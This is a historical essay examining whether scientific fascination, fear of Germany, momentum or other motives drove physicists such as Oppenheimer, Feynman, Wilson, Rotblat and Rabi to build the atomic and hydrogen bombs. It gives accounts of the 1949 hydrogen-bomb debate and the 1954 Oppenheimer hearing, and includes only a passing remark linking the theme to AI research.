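# "Technically sweet": scientific fascination and moral doubt in the making of nuclear weapons, and the comparison with AI

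## Oppenheimer's phrase and the two bombs it refers to

On 13 April 1954 the American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer told a government board that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it". People argue about what to do with it, he said, only once they have succeeded technically. Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, was testifying in his own defence at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. He was speaking of the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that he had opposed in 1949 and accepted in 1951, and he then applied the remark to the atomic bomb too. Writers on science and war still quote the phrase to explain why scientists build dangerous things, and some AI researchers now apply it to their own work.

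The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, had suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, the closed hearing lasted four weeks and ended with the loss of his clearance, a decision that the Secretary of Energy vacated in December 2022. A day-by-day index of the proceedings, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, lists forty witnesses, thirty-two for Oppenheimer and eight for the Commission. His exact words come from a typed transcript that contains errors, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single word. In one place the transcript has Oppenheimer saying that you can't make "an anomalous rise twice"; according to a writer cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*,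 he had said "an omelet".

### Fission, fusion and the two bombs

Both bombs take their energy from the nucleus, the dense core of the atom, but in opposite ways. In fission, a neutron (a particle with no electric charge) strikes the nucleus of a heavy element such as uranium and splits it in two. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In fusion, two light nuclei, typically of hydrogen, join into a heavier one and release energy. Fusion has no chain reaction to keep it going. It needs extreme temperature and pressure and stops when those conditions fail, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Understanding the Difference Between Nuclear Fission and Fusion Technologies*.

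To make a fission bomb, designers have to bring enough material together, a "critical mass", fast enough that the chain reaction spreads before the material blows itself apart. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) describes two solutions. The simpler one was a gun that fired one piece of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, into another. That method would not work for plutonium, an artificial element, because impurities would set off the reaction too early and the bomb would fizzle. For plutonium the designers turned to implosion, in which explosives around the metal send a symmetrical shock wave inward and compress it. This works because a chain reaction needs less material when the material is denser.

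Early documents call the hydrogen bomb the "Super". It uses the energy of a fission explosion to make heavy forms of hydrogen fuse (Union of Concerned Scientists, *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*, 2016). Starting the fusion was the hard part. The historians Galison and Bernstein (1989) report in *In Any Light* that fusing deuterium, the cheaper of the two heavy forms, required temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees, and that by February 1944 physicists feared the deuterium would lose heat too quickly to reach them. Adding tritium, the other form, would lower the required temperature, but tritium was extremely difficult to produce.

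Once a hydrogen bomb's fuel ignites, there is no natural limit to the size of the explosion, so a designer could make it larger by adding more fuel. The fuel cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars per gram for the material of a fission bomb. The first atomic explosion, in 1945, released about as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT. The first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, released the equivalent of 10.4 million tons, roughly five hundred times as much.

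A physicist who badly wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb design worked could find out only if somebody built it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that no experiment short of an actual test would do much to settle the question, and that more theory would help but could not be decisive. The committee still put the odds of success within five years at better than even, given a concerted effort.

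The work on both bombs was a problem of design, not a search for new laws of nature. In *Farewell, Los Alamos*, a speech of 2 November 1945 that the laboratory republished in 2023, Oppenheimer told his former colleagues that atomic weapons had involved no revolutionary ideas and that he did not feel any of them had learned very much, "in a deep sense", from the work. Fascination, meaning the pull of an interesting problem on the person working on it, came mostly from working out how to make known physics do something very difficult.

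### From fission to the hearing, 1939–1954

The dates below follow Fehner and Gosling and Galison and Bernstein except where an entry names another source.

- 1939: Physicists take up the discovery of fission, which two chemists in Berlin had made just before Christmas 1938. In August Albert Einstein, with the help of the Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard, writes to President Roosevelt that uranium might yield extremely powerful bombs and that German physicists are at work on it.
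- 1941–42: The Italian émigré physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleague Edward Teller discuss using an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium. PBS's *Race for the Superbomb* puts Fermi's suggestion in September 1941, Galison and Bernstein put a lunch conversation about it in early 1942. On either date the idea of the hydrogen bomb is older than the laboratory that built the atomic one.
- 1942: With the United States now at war, the government commits itself to a full-scale bomb programme under the Army, the Manhattan Project. In November, by the timeline of the Nevada National Security Site (2023), it selects Los Alamos, New Mexico, as the site of the bomb laboratory.
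- 1943: Los Alamos opens under Oppenheimer. It had, in the account of the National Nuclear Security Administration (2020), a single purpose, to design and build an atomic bomb, but in the autumn Teller also starts systematic theoretical work there on the hydrogen bomb.
- 1945: Germany surrenders on 7 May. On 16 July the laboratory explodes a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test. The United States bombs Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrenders on 14 August.
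- 1946: President Truman signs the law that creates the Atomic Energy Commission, which takes over the Manhattan Project from the Army. The General Advisory Committee meets for the first time the following January, with Oppenheimer as chairman.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb on 29 August, the date in the Department of Energy's *Postscript*. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee advises against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb.
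- 1950: On 31 January Truman announces that the United States will try to develop it.
- 1951: Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam arrive at the design that makes it workable.
- 1952: On 1 November, as the U.S. Army's *The Island Is Missing* records, the United States tests its first hydrogen bomb at Eniwetok in the Pacific. The device, "Mike", weighed 82 tons by the account in Time, and no aircraft could have delivered it.
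- 1954: The hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance opens on 12 April, and the Commission rules against him on 29 June.

The General Advisory Committee had nine part-time members and no staff beyond a secretary, and it could only make recommendations. At least six of its original members had worked closely with Los Alamos during the war, so several of the people who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had helped to make the atomic bomb.

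### Three claims about fascination

People who quote Oppenheimer's sentence tend to run together three claims:

- Fascination brought scientists into weapons work.
- Fascination kept them there when their original reason for coming had gone.
- Fascination stopped them from asking whether to build the weapon at all.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, one physicist might join out of fear of Germany and stay because the work was absorbing, while another might join for the physics and raise objections from the first week.

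They also call for different evidence. For joining, the relevant evidence is the record from the time of recruitment, including letters, refusals, and what the recruiter said about the scientific problem and the war. The ideal comparison would be with scientists who heard the same appeal to patriotism on behalf of a dull project. Scientists' recollections of how exciting the laboratory was do not help much, since the excitement may have begun after they arrived.

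Explaining why scientists stayed on the project requires evidence from after the original reason, fear of a German bomb, had weakened, and that evidence has to include the people who left. Germany's surrender, ten weeks before Trinity, is a convenient starting date, although the fear did not vanish on one day. Oppenheimer recalled in his 1945 speech that it had worn off "a little" as it became clear that the Allies would win in any case. Anyone who credits fascination must also show that it kept scientists there at that point, rather than the war with Japan, the test date or the unfinished job.

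The claim about not asking is the hardest to test because it explains why people didn't raise a question. It concerns moral hesitation, which here means doubt about whether to do the work at all, not doubt about how to use the product.

Scientists may stay silent about a weapon because of secrecy, or because they agree that it is necessary. Galison and Bernstein found that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, whereas by 1949 many prominent scientists were questioning the ethics of the hydrogen bomb. The war seems to explain the earlier silence at least as well as scientific fascination does. The hydrogen bomb was still an uncertain sketch in 1949, and so less fascinating, but it was in technical trouble in 1944 too, and the same historians report that none of the Los Alamos scientists then expressed moral, scientific or strategic doubts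 about pursuing it. The comparison is loose, though, because the hydrogen bomb had low priority in 1944 and nobody had to decide much about it.

### The rival motives

In the 1945 speech, Oppenheimer listed several motives: fear that the enemy would get the weapon first, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and political arguments, such as that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it. He said he had probably voiced all of them at one time or another. Then he set them aside for what he called an "organic necessity." A scientist, he said, believes that it is good to find out how the world works and to hand mankind the greatest possible power over it. This conviction about the value of knowledge is not quite the same as fascination, since someone can hold it while working on a problem that bores him.

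Five other motives compete with fascination as explanations.

Fear of an enemy is the belief that a hostile state will get the weapon first and use it, or will win the war without it. Einstein's 1939 letter is the standard example. If fear drives the work, the work should slow down when the enemy is beaten or turns out to have no bomb.

Duty is the sense that one owes the work to a country, an employer or science. It includes obedience to orders and does not depend on whether the task is interesting.

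Competition is the wish to be ahead of a rival, whether a state, a laboratory or a colleague. It overlaps with fear, but it can exist without a present threat. On 31 May 1945, with Germany beaten and the Soviet Union still an ally, the future Secretary of State James Byrnes urged an official committee to push nuclear research as fast as possible so that the United States would stay ahead. According to the minutes that Galison and Bernstein quote, those present generally agreed.

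Career here means posts, reputation, money and influence. Galison and Bernstein write that the hydrogen bomb advanced some careers and damaged others. Teller, who pressed for it, successfully lobbied for a new weapons laboratory. James Conant, president of Harvard, opposed it and by some accounts may have lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences as a result.

Momentum is a project's tendency to continue, through commitments, schedules and habit, after its original reason has gone. Strictly speaking, it is a property of the project rather than a state of mind. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Galison and Bernstein write that a project begun in fear of Nazi Germany had taken on "a larger momentum", with fundamental physics to explore and bigger weapons to recommend for peacetime.

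### What would count against fascination

One person can have several of these motives at once. Teller pressed for the hydrogen bomb for both scientific and strategic reasons, and people can enjoy work they do out of fear. So a scientist's report that the work was thrilling does not show that he did it for the thrill. Oppenheimer made a similar point in 1945, when he warned that people's accounts of their motives may not be adequate.

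Cases in which a scientist's interest in the work did not match his conduct are more useful. Fascination was not necessary for a scientist who found the work dull but stayed, and it was not sufficient for one who found it thrilling but left. A few such people would not refute the claim for everybody else, but if they were common, fascination would look more like a pleasant accompaniment to the work than a cause of it. The best support for the claim would be a scientist who changed his mind when the design improved and nothing else had changed.

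Oppenheimer and Fermi changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb several times. They endorsed it during the war and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer, despite some doubts, also supported the Commission's efforts. Both turned against it once more in the autumn of 1949, after the Soviet test. Galison and Bernstein trace these reversals partly to correct the picture of two fixed camps, which they blame on too much reliance on the transcript of the 1954 hearing. No workable design appeared in those four years, so a sudden technical attraction cannot explain the reversals. That counts against fascination as the main influence on their advice to the government, though they may have been as drawn to the problem as ever while working on the calculations.

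## Why physicists joined the atomic bomb project and what absorbed them, 1939–1944

The physicist Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when he was asked to work on the atomic bomb, and at first he refused. Robert Wilson, another physicist there, came to his room and told him in confidence that he had funds to try a new way of separating the isotopes of uranium, the forms of the metal that differ in weight. This was a step towards making a bomb, and there was a meeting about it at three o'clock. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that he said no, went back to his thesis "for about three minutes", and then began to pace the floor. He reasoned that Hitler's Germany could obviously develop a bomb too, and the possibility that it would do so first was "very much of a fright". He went to the meeting, and by four o'clock he had a desk and was calculating whether Wilson's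 method could work.

Feynman already knew what the problem was when he refused to join, so the thought of Germany seems to have changed his mind three minutes later. He told the story long afterwards, to an audience he wanted to amuse, and he may have tidied it. But he also remembered that the others at Princeton had stopped their own research to join. They already had problems they had chosen for themselves, so the pull of an interesting problem was probably not their main reason for joining.

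Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), he said he supposed each person had asked himself the moral question before joining the project, and that he certainly had. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) reports that he decided the Allies had to have the bomb first, to deter Germany from using one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain in early 1944 and left that December, had struggled with the same question and reached the same answer.

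Joseph Hirschfelder, a chemist at Los Alamos, remembered no such struggle. In a passage from the physicist B. Cameron Reed's collection of quotations about the project, Hirschfelder says there was "no moral issue" about working on the bomb, because the fate of the civilised world depended on succeeding before the Germans. He and Wilson give the same reason for going ahead, though they disagree about whether people hesitated.

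### From Princeton to New Mexico

Joining the bomb project and going to Los Alamos were often separate steps. Wilson's isotope work at Princeton ended when the project's leaders chose other methods, leaving about twenty people with equipment and training but no task. Oppenheimer was anxious to have the whole group. Feynman recalls that they were told they would all go to New Mexico and grew so impatient that they left before the laboratory was ready. Fear and fascination probably explain their move less well than the fact that they were already doing war work, their part of it had ended, and there was more to do at Los Alamos.

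Oppenheimer's manner helped too. Feynman's wife had tuberculosis, and Oppenheimer worried about whether there would be a hospital for her. Wilson said he always felt about a foot taller in Oppenheimer's presence. Wilson was less impressed by him as an organiser, at least at first, and went to Berkeley with another physicist to complain that there was no plan.

Wilson also tried to discuss the politics of the bomb with Oppenheimer, who was recruiting him, when they talked at various airports. He wanted to know why the Russians, who were allies, had no part in the project. He expected terrible problems after the war if they were left out. Oppenheimer always changed the subject. Wilson did not know why, but guessed that Oppenheimer was afraid of being overheard or did not entirely trust a young man who asked awkward questions.

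Oppenheimer was much more willing to discuss the science. On 11 March 1943, in *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi* (Oppenheimer, 1943), he proposed a three-week conference on the laboratory's scientific problems. He wrote that the project had kept its people's knowledge in separate compartments, and that they had a good deal to gain from "a leisurely and thorough discussion". Fermi was already working on the project in Chicago, so the letter doesn't show why he joined, but it suggests that Los Alamos could offer physicists open discussion after a year or two of compartmentalized work.

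### Rabi's refusal

Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who was helping to run the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, declined to become Oppenheimer's associate director at Los Alamos. He and his colleague Robert Bacher had already persuaded Oppenheimer that Los Alamos should be a civilian laboratory, not a military one. In *I. I. Rabi*, a television interview with Moyers, Rabi said he had told Oppenheimer that he was very serious about the war and that "We could lose it with insufficient radar." He said he had opposed only his own participation, not the project.

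This was a judgement about odds, because radar was already helping to find aircraft and submarines, while nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would work. Bacher joined the bomb project, but according to Lamperti he said that many of Rabi's colleagues at the radar laboratory thought it crazy to take people off radar for "this fool's project out there".

Rabi reportedly had a second objection, that a bomb was a poor culmination of three centuries of physics. This objection to the weapon itself is hard to reconcile with what he told Moyers, but it fits better with other remarks that Lamperti quotes. Rabi said he had been strongly against bombing ever since he saw pictures of the Japanese attack on a suburb of Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". He was not consistent, since he minded less when the bombs fell on Germans, and he later accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and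 Nagasaki. His wife also did not want to move, and they thought Los Alamos would be bad for the children. Radar is the best supported of these reasons, because Rabi gave it himself and spent the war acting on it. He was also willing to visit Los Alamos as a consultant, which a man with a firm objection to the weapon would probably not have done.

He told Moyers that the project was "a real, real adventure", and spoke with delight about calculating the properties of materials that had not existed before. If he felt that way in 1943, fascination was not enough to make him join. But he was looking back at a success, and his excitement may have come later. As late as 1944 he advised Oppenheimer to forget about implosion because it would never work.

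### Why the laboratory needed implosion

Rabi had good reason for his doubt. When Los Alamos opened, its scientists hoped to use the gun method for both uranium and plutonium. They knew that alpha particles from plutonium knock neutrons out of impurities in the metal, and that these neutrons could set off the reaction too early. The laboratory's chemists therefore set out to make the plutonium extremely pure.

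In 1944 the laboratory discovered that purifying the plutonium chemically would not be enough. Plutonium from the large production reactors contained too much of a second isotope, whose nuclei split spontaneously and released neutrons. In the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), an interview about the making of the bomb, Oppenheimer explained that chemistry could not help because the neutrons came from the plutonium itself. Only a further separation of isotopes, which would have been very difficult, could have removed their source.

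The gun design would still work for uranium-235, but there was not enough of it for a series of bombs. Meanwhile the government had built a huge plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. The physicist John Manley, whom Reed quotes, said the choice was to junk the whole investment or find another way to assemble the metal. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's wartime history, recorded that in mid-1944 no experimental result gave good reason to believe a plutonium bomb was possible. Fermi said he didn't like the idea of plutonium piling up on the shelves.

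The other way was implosion. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had come to Los Alamos keen to assemble the bomb from all sides at once, and at first he thought of using explosives to push a solid body inward. The mathematician John von Neumann then pointed out that well-focused explosives around a small amount of plutonium could compress it so fast that stray neutrons would hardly matter. Under that pressure the metal would flow like a liquid, and because the bomb needed so little plutonium, it might be ready earlier.

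Implosion was a much cleverer idea than the gun, but physicists went back to it because they had to. By Oppenheimer's account, the first, rather radical designs gave every sign of not working, and he thought the whole programme might have been "discouraged out of existence" if the gun had not failed for plutonium.

The design they then pursued was also more conservative. At one point Oppenheimer suggested using implosion for uranium as well, to get more out of scarce material. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, turned down this better design because he wanted certainty and speed. Oppenheimer later thought that Groves was probably right.

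### The problems of 1944

In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The chemists' problem had been, in his words, "shot out from under them", since the plutonium no longer had to be so pure, and many of them moved to other work. Wilson describes in *A Reluctant Division Leader* how the experimental physicists' division, headed by Bacher, split into Gadget Division, which was to develop the plutonium bomb, and Research Division, which kept four groups that did nuclear measurements.

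One hard new problem was using explosives to squeeze the plutonium evenly from every side. A light material pushing on a dense one is unstable, so any unevenness tends to grow. Another was building an initiator, a device at the centre that released a burst of neutrons at the moment of greatest compression and not before. The designers required the chance of having no neutron at the right time to be less than one in 10,000.

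They also had to find out what happened inside an explosion that was over almost at once. In one experiment they put a strong radioactive source in the middle of a small model and set off the explosives around it. As the metal became denser, less radiation reached the instruments outside. The physicists tried to work out how far the metal had been compressed, and for how long, from traces lasting about a millionth of a second. Oppenheimer remembered these as subtle and difficult experiments that never gave overwhelming confidence that nothing had been missed.

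Feynman said that all science stopped during the war except for the little done at Los Alamos, and that even that was "mostly engineering". Oppenheimer went further. Time quotes him as saying that what happened during the war "was not science" but a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known". Both remarks count against the simple explanation that curiosity about nature drove the work, but the physicists could still have been fascinated by a hard design problem.

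### What people enjoyed

Much of the pleasure physicists remembered came from each other's company. Before moving to New Mexico, Feynman toured the groups in Chicago to collect their problems, and one of his suggestions solved in half an hour a problem that had held people up for three months. When he arrived at Los Alamos, most of the senior theorists happened to be away, and Hans Bethe, the German-born head of the Theoretical Division, needed someone to argue with. Feynman, who forgot whom he was talking to when discussing physics, told Bethe he was crazy. Bethe made him a group leader with four people under him. The two used to race at mental arithmetic, and after several years Feynman was winning about one time in four.

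Wilson took his new job because of a similar attraction. When Oppenheimer asked him to head the Research Division, Wilson shouted that he wouldn't do it, since he had come to do physics and not to be an administrator. Oppenheimer sent Fermi to persuade him. Wilson held out until Fermi offered to help with the technical work and to meet him every Friday after lunch to talk about physics. Wilson writes that he was then ready to "sell my soul". He had already been at the laboratory for more than a year, so the bargain doesn't explain why he came.

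The laboratory was also unusually open internally. Groves had wanted each person to know only his own task, but scientists at Los Alamos heard about the whole problem. Oppenheimer believed that implosion might never have been solved if people had been given an assignment "rather than told the problem". He gave the example of Hirschfelder, whose role was not very central, but who worked out that the explosion would produce fallout, radioactive material coming down from the cloud, though nobody had been assigned the question. Openness had a practical purpose, but it also gave chemists and junior theorists a share in problems that a stricter system would have kept from them.

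Absorption in the work could be dangerous. In 1945 Wilson helped a physicist who was stacking small cubes of a uranium compound to see how close the pile came to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Wilson was "thrilled in expectation" until he wondered why the neutron counter was silent. Its voltage was off, and when they switched it on it "started blazing away". Adding a few more cubes could have been lethal. Wilson complained up to Oppenheimer, but everyone was "hysterically busy" and he was due at the Trinity test site the next day, so he let the matter drop. He later wrote that he might have saved two lives if he had stayed to pursue it.

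### Teller and the implosion calculations

Edward Teller backed implosion as soon as Neddermeyer proposed it, but he did not want to do the detailed calculations. His superior, Bethe (1989), gives the main account in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954. Bethe credits Teller with being the first to suggest that implosion would compress the metal beyond its normal density. In 1944 Teller became responsible for all the theoretical work on implosion, but then declined to lead the group that would calculate it in detail, when the division was very short of people. Partly for this reason, the laboratory brought in British scientists under Rudolf Peierls, including Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy. After what Bethe calls two failures to do the expected work, and at Teller's own request, Bethe relieved him and his group of further duties on the wartime atomic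 bomb.

Bethe complained that Teller spent long hours on alternative ways to assemble an atomic bomb, or on unlikely ways the main design might fail, and that he wanted the project to run "like a theoretical physics seminar". Bethe also says that Teller worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and dates the calculations by Teller's group from 1944 to 1946, but he does not say outright that Teller dropped implosion for the hydrogen bomb.

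Years later, Teller explained that he was not particularly good at detailed calculation and had wanted to continue with the hydrogen bomb and other new subjects. Others shared his interest in the hydrogen bomb, and Bethe himself writes that several groups came to Los Alamos in 1943 specifically to work on it. Bethe was not a neutral witness. He had once counted Teller among his best friends, and he wrote his essay in the year of the Oppenheimer hearing, to answer a book that gave Los Alamos no credit for the hydrogen bomb.

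Still, the two men more or less agree that Teller liked new ideas better than long computations. He acted on that preference during the war, after the laboratory had concluded that the hydrogen bomb was a long-range project. Fear of a German bomb would have been a reason to stay with implosion. Fascination explains Teller's choice better than any other wartime choice described here, though he was choosing between two weapons, not deciding whether to start making them.

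### Fear of Germany as the reason for joining

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. Holton (1981) notes that Germany started a bomb project considerably before the Allies and had excellent nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, in whose laboratory fission was discovered. Rabi told Moyers that the fear was strong in people like the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who knew the German scientists well and greatly respected them. Some assumed the Germans were better. Lamperti thinks in hindsight that the Allies should not have built the bomb, but does not see how anyone could have justified deciding against it in 1940 or 1941.

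The radar laboratory offers a rough comparison. It also drew physicists away from their research, but without a new source of energy to attract them. Rabi said that the war took him out of the best period of his life, when he was "going great guns". So hostility to the Nazis was enough to make physicists give up work they loved for work that was merely useful, although radar had interesting problems of its own. But anyone who was mainly worried about losing to Germany had a good case for staying with radar, and Lamperti argues that moving people from radar to the bomb must have lengthened the war to some extent.

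We can't rely too heavily on the physicists' own accounts of their motives, for two reasons. Most date from long after Hiroshima, when fear of Hitler was a much more respectable motive to admit than curiosity about whether the bomb would work. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a physicist in 1941 had to understand fission to be frightened of it, and he usually understood it because it had interested him first. Wilson broke the secrecy rules because he was sure that Feynman would see he had to join once he knew what the work was. He may have been counting on Feynman's fear or on his fascination.

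Even with those doubts, fear of a German bomb is a better explanation than technical interest for why physicists joined. Feynman had already heard the technical problem when he refused, and Wilson and Rotblat had moral objections that an interesting problem would not have overcome. Fear overcame those objections, at least while they believed Germany might build a bomb.

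## Staying at Los Alamos after the German threat ended, 1944–1945

In October 1944, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, visited Los Alamos and told Joseph Rotblat that, according to new intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat decided to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the laboratory kept working, tested its plutonium device ten weeks later and had two bombs ready for Japan by August. Fear of Germany therefore can't explain why the physicists were still there in July, though it may explain why most of them came.

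### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat had grown uneasy soon after he arrived. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said the size of the American effort had made him doubt the German threat. The United States was spending enormous sums and still struggling with implosion, so he did not see how Germany could make a bomb more cheaply in the middle of a war.

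In March 1944 General Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging, and remarked that the purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Soviet troops were then dying in their thousands on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat was stunned. His memory of the wording varied. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), part of which the same museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*, Groves calls this "the real purpose", but in the 1989 interview he calls it the much weaker "one purpose". Rotblat also talked to Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news and who foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chadwick's news finally made Rotblat decide to leave, and he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had not been the deciding factor.

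Before Rotblat left, the laboratory's security chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had reported invented conversations on dates when he was somewhere else. The security chief admitted that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. That was part of the reason, but his colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning the main one.

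The secrecy mattered to the people who stayed. Robert Wilson, who had doubts about the bomb before he joined, said in a documentary by Jon Else that he did not know "a single instance" of anyone who left or even suggested leaving. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations about the project, reproduces the passage. Rotblat had left over the question that troubled Wilson, but Wilson had never heard of this and so could not take courage from it. The museum describes Rotblat as the only scientist who quit for moral reasons. That may be right, but anyone else who left on moral grounds might also have had to give a different reason.

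Rotblat's position was also unusual because he answered to his friend Chadwick, not to Oppenheimer. He had begun bomb research in England on his own initiative, and thought this made him more responsible for it than people whom others had recruited. He also knew early that there was no German bomb, which most of his colleagues did not. This surprised the historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him in 1989. Sherwin had understood that firm knowledge came only with Alsos, an American intelligence mission that investigated German nuclear research. Philip Morrison, another Los Alamos physicist, had told Sherwin that he was still trying to work out German intentions from the movement of supplies "until quite late".

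In December 1944, many of Rotblat's colleagues still had some reason to fear Germany, or at least had no official word that they could stop. May 1945 is a better date for judging them, because Germany had by then been defeated. They also had no similar reason to fear Japan. According to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make an atomic bomb, yet few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

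### Rotblat's explanation of why the others stayed

In 1985, Rotblat wrote about why scientists who had come because of Germany did not quit when he did. The reason they gave most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the time to debate the bomb's use would come after the test. Others were ready to wait longer because they believed that a bomb that ended the war with Japan quickly would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.

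Rotblat's ranking of reasons for staying at Los Alamos covers only a minority of the scientists there, though writers often apply it to all of them. He described all three groups as scientists with a social conscience. The majority, in his view, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Curiosity therefore comes first only among people who felt they needed a reason. Robert Serber, an American physicist at Los Alamos, may have belonged to the majority. Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies* describes him as one of those who think scientists should do research for its own sake and leave the consequences to others.

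The ranking is weak evidence. Rotblat based it on conversations, not a survey, and these took place either before he announced that he was leaving or much later, because he was not allowed to discuss the matter in between. He published his account forty years afterwards, and only because an editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pressed him to write it. He was not at Los Alamos in 1945, when the decision to stay was hardest to justify, so he relied on what people later told him about those months. A physicist who had told Rotblat about wanting to see the test might have had different reasons for staying by June 1945.

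On the other hand, Rotblat had worked with these people and liked many of them, and curiosity is not a flattering motive for making a weapon. After Hiroshima, they would have found it easier to tell a man who had left on principle that they had stayed to save soldiers' lives. They gave curiosity as their reason more often, which makes it somewhat more believable.

In a later conversation, the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said his colleagues felt that, "having gone so far", they would like to see whether the calculations proved right in practice. Their curiosity came partly from the work they had already done. He also gave more weight to Japan, saying that many people changed their minds about using the bomb when they learned how cruelly the Japanese treated prisoners of war, and that this probably applied even to Oppenheimer.

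The Army had assigned several hundred soldiers with technical training to Los Alamos, and they could not resign, whether or not the work fascinated them. One of them, the future physicist Val Fitch, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that he enjoyed "unbounded intellectual activity" there, and that he was very lucky to have this as his Army experience while people he knew were fighting in Europe and the Pacific.

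### Wilson's meeting

Before Germany surrendered, at least one group discussed whether to continue. Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", a title he modelled on solemn lectures he remembered from Princeton. "Gadget" was the laboratory's name for the bomb. Oppenheimer called him in and suggested that it might be wiser not to hold the meeting, because Wilson would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

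About twenty people met in the building that housed the laboratory's cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In his 1982 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Wilson recalled "a pretty intense discussion" of why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was won or nearly won. He remembered that it was very cold and that the physicist Victor Weisskopf was there. He was unsure of the date but put it between January and April 1945.

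Oppenheimer came and, by Wilson's account, dominated the meeting. He argued that the delegates to the United Nations' founding conference, soon to open in San Francisco, needed to know that atomic bombs were possible before they designed a peace. The scientists already distrusted the military for its secrecy and thought it might try to hide an untested bomb after the war. Any other country could eventually make one, so the new organisation would have been planned without knowledge of the most important weapon in the world. The group agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it, if only so that governments could negotiate a real peace.

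This was a serious argument, and Oppenheimer seems to have believed it. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953), he wrote of an impression at the time that the bomb might mark not only the end of a terrible war but the end of such wars. The argument was also convenient, because it turned a worry about the bomb into a reason to finish it.

The argument also had a deadline, because the San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945 and delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first bomb test. If the point was to inform the founders of the United Nations, it had failed by then, yet the work did not slow down. Still, the Los Alamos meeting counts against the idea that fascination stopped the scientists from asking whether to go on. Some of them did ask, and a director they admired gave them a political answer.

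Wilson later judged himself harshly. He told Else that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, given everything he believed before, during and after the war. The idea "simply was not in the air", he said. Their life had been directed towards one thing, "as though we had been programmed to do that". He was describing momentum more than fascination, and he did not mention the physics. He was a little unfair to himself, since he had called a meeting where people discussed why the laboratory should continue, though apparently not whether any of them should leave.

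### Feynman's confession

Richard Feynman remembered no such debate. In a 1981 BBC television interview, printed in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (Feynman, 1998), he said that he had started work on the bomb because the Germans were a danger, and had then, "immorally I would say", forgotten that reason. When Germany was defeated, "not the singlest thought" came to him that he ought to reconsider.

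Feynman explained that once you have decided to do a project like this, you keep working to make it succeed. In his 1975 talk he had put more weight on enjoyment: you start for a good reason, you work very hard, "it's a pleasure, it's excitement", and you stop thinking. An acquaintance who spoke to Web of Stories recalled him saying that they were so caught up in the "technical wonder" of the work that they hardly noticed its original purpose had gone. These are the clearest statements by anyone at Los Alamos that absorption in the work drove out moral hesitation, but they all date from thirty years or more after the event.

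A letter Feynman wrote to his mother about the Trinity test complicates his later account. He wrote it three weeks after the test, just after Hiroshima, and Valiunas (2018) quotes it in *Richard Feynman and the Pleasure Principle*. Everyone was "proud as hell of what they had done", Feynman told her, adding, "Maybe we can end the war soon." So he had a purpose in mind by August, and perhaps earlier that summer. He may never have deliberately replaced the German threat with the war against Japan as his reason for working on the bomb, but the second reason was available while that war continued. This makes his failure to reconsider less strange than he later made it sound.

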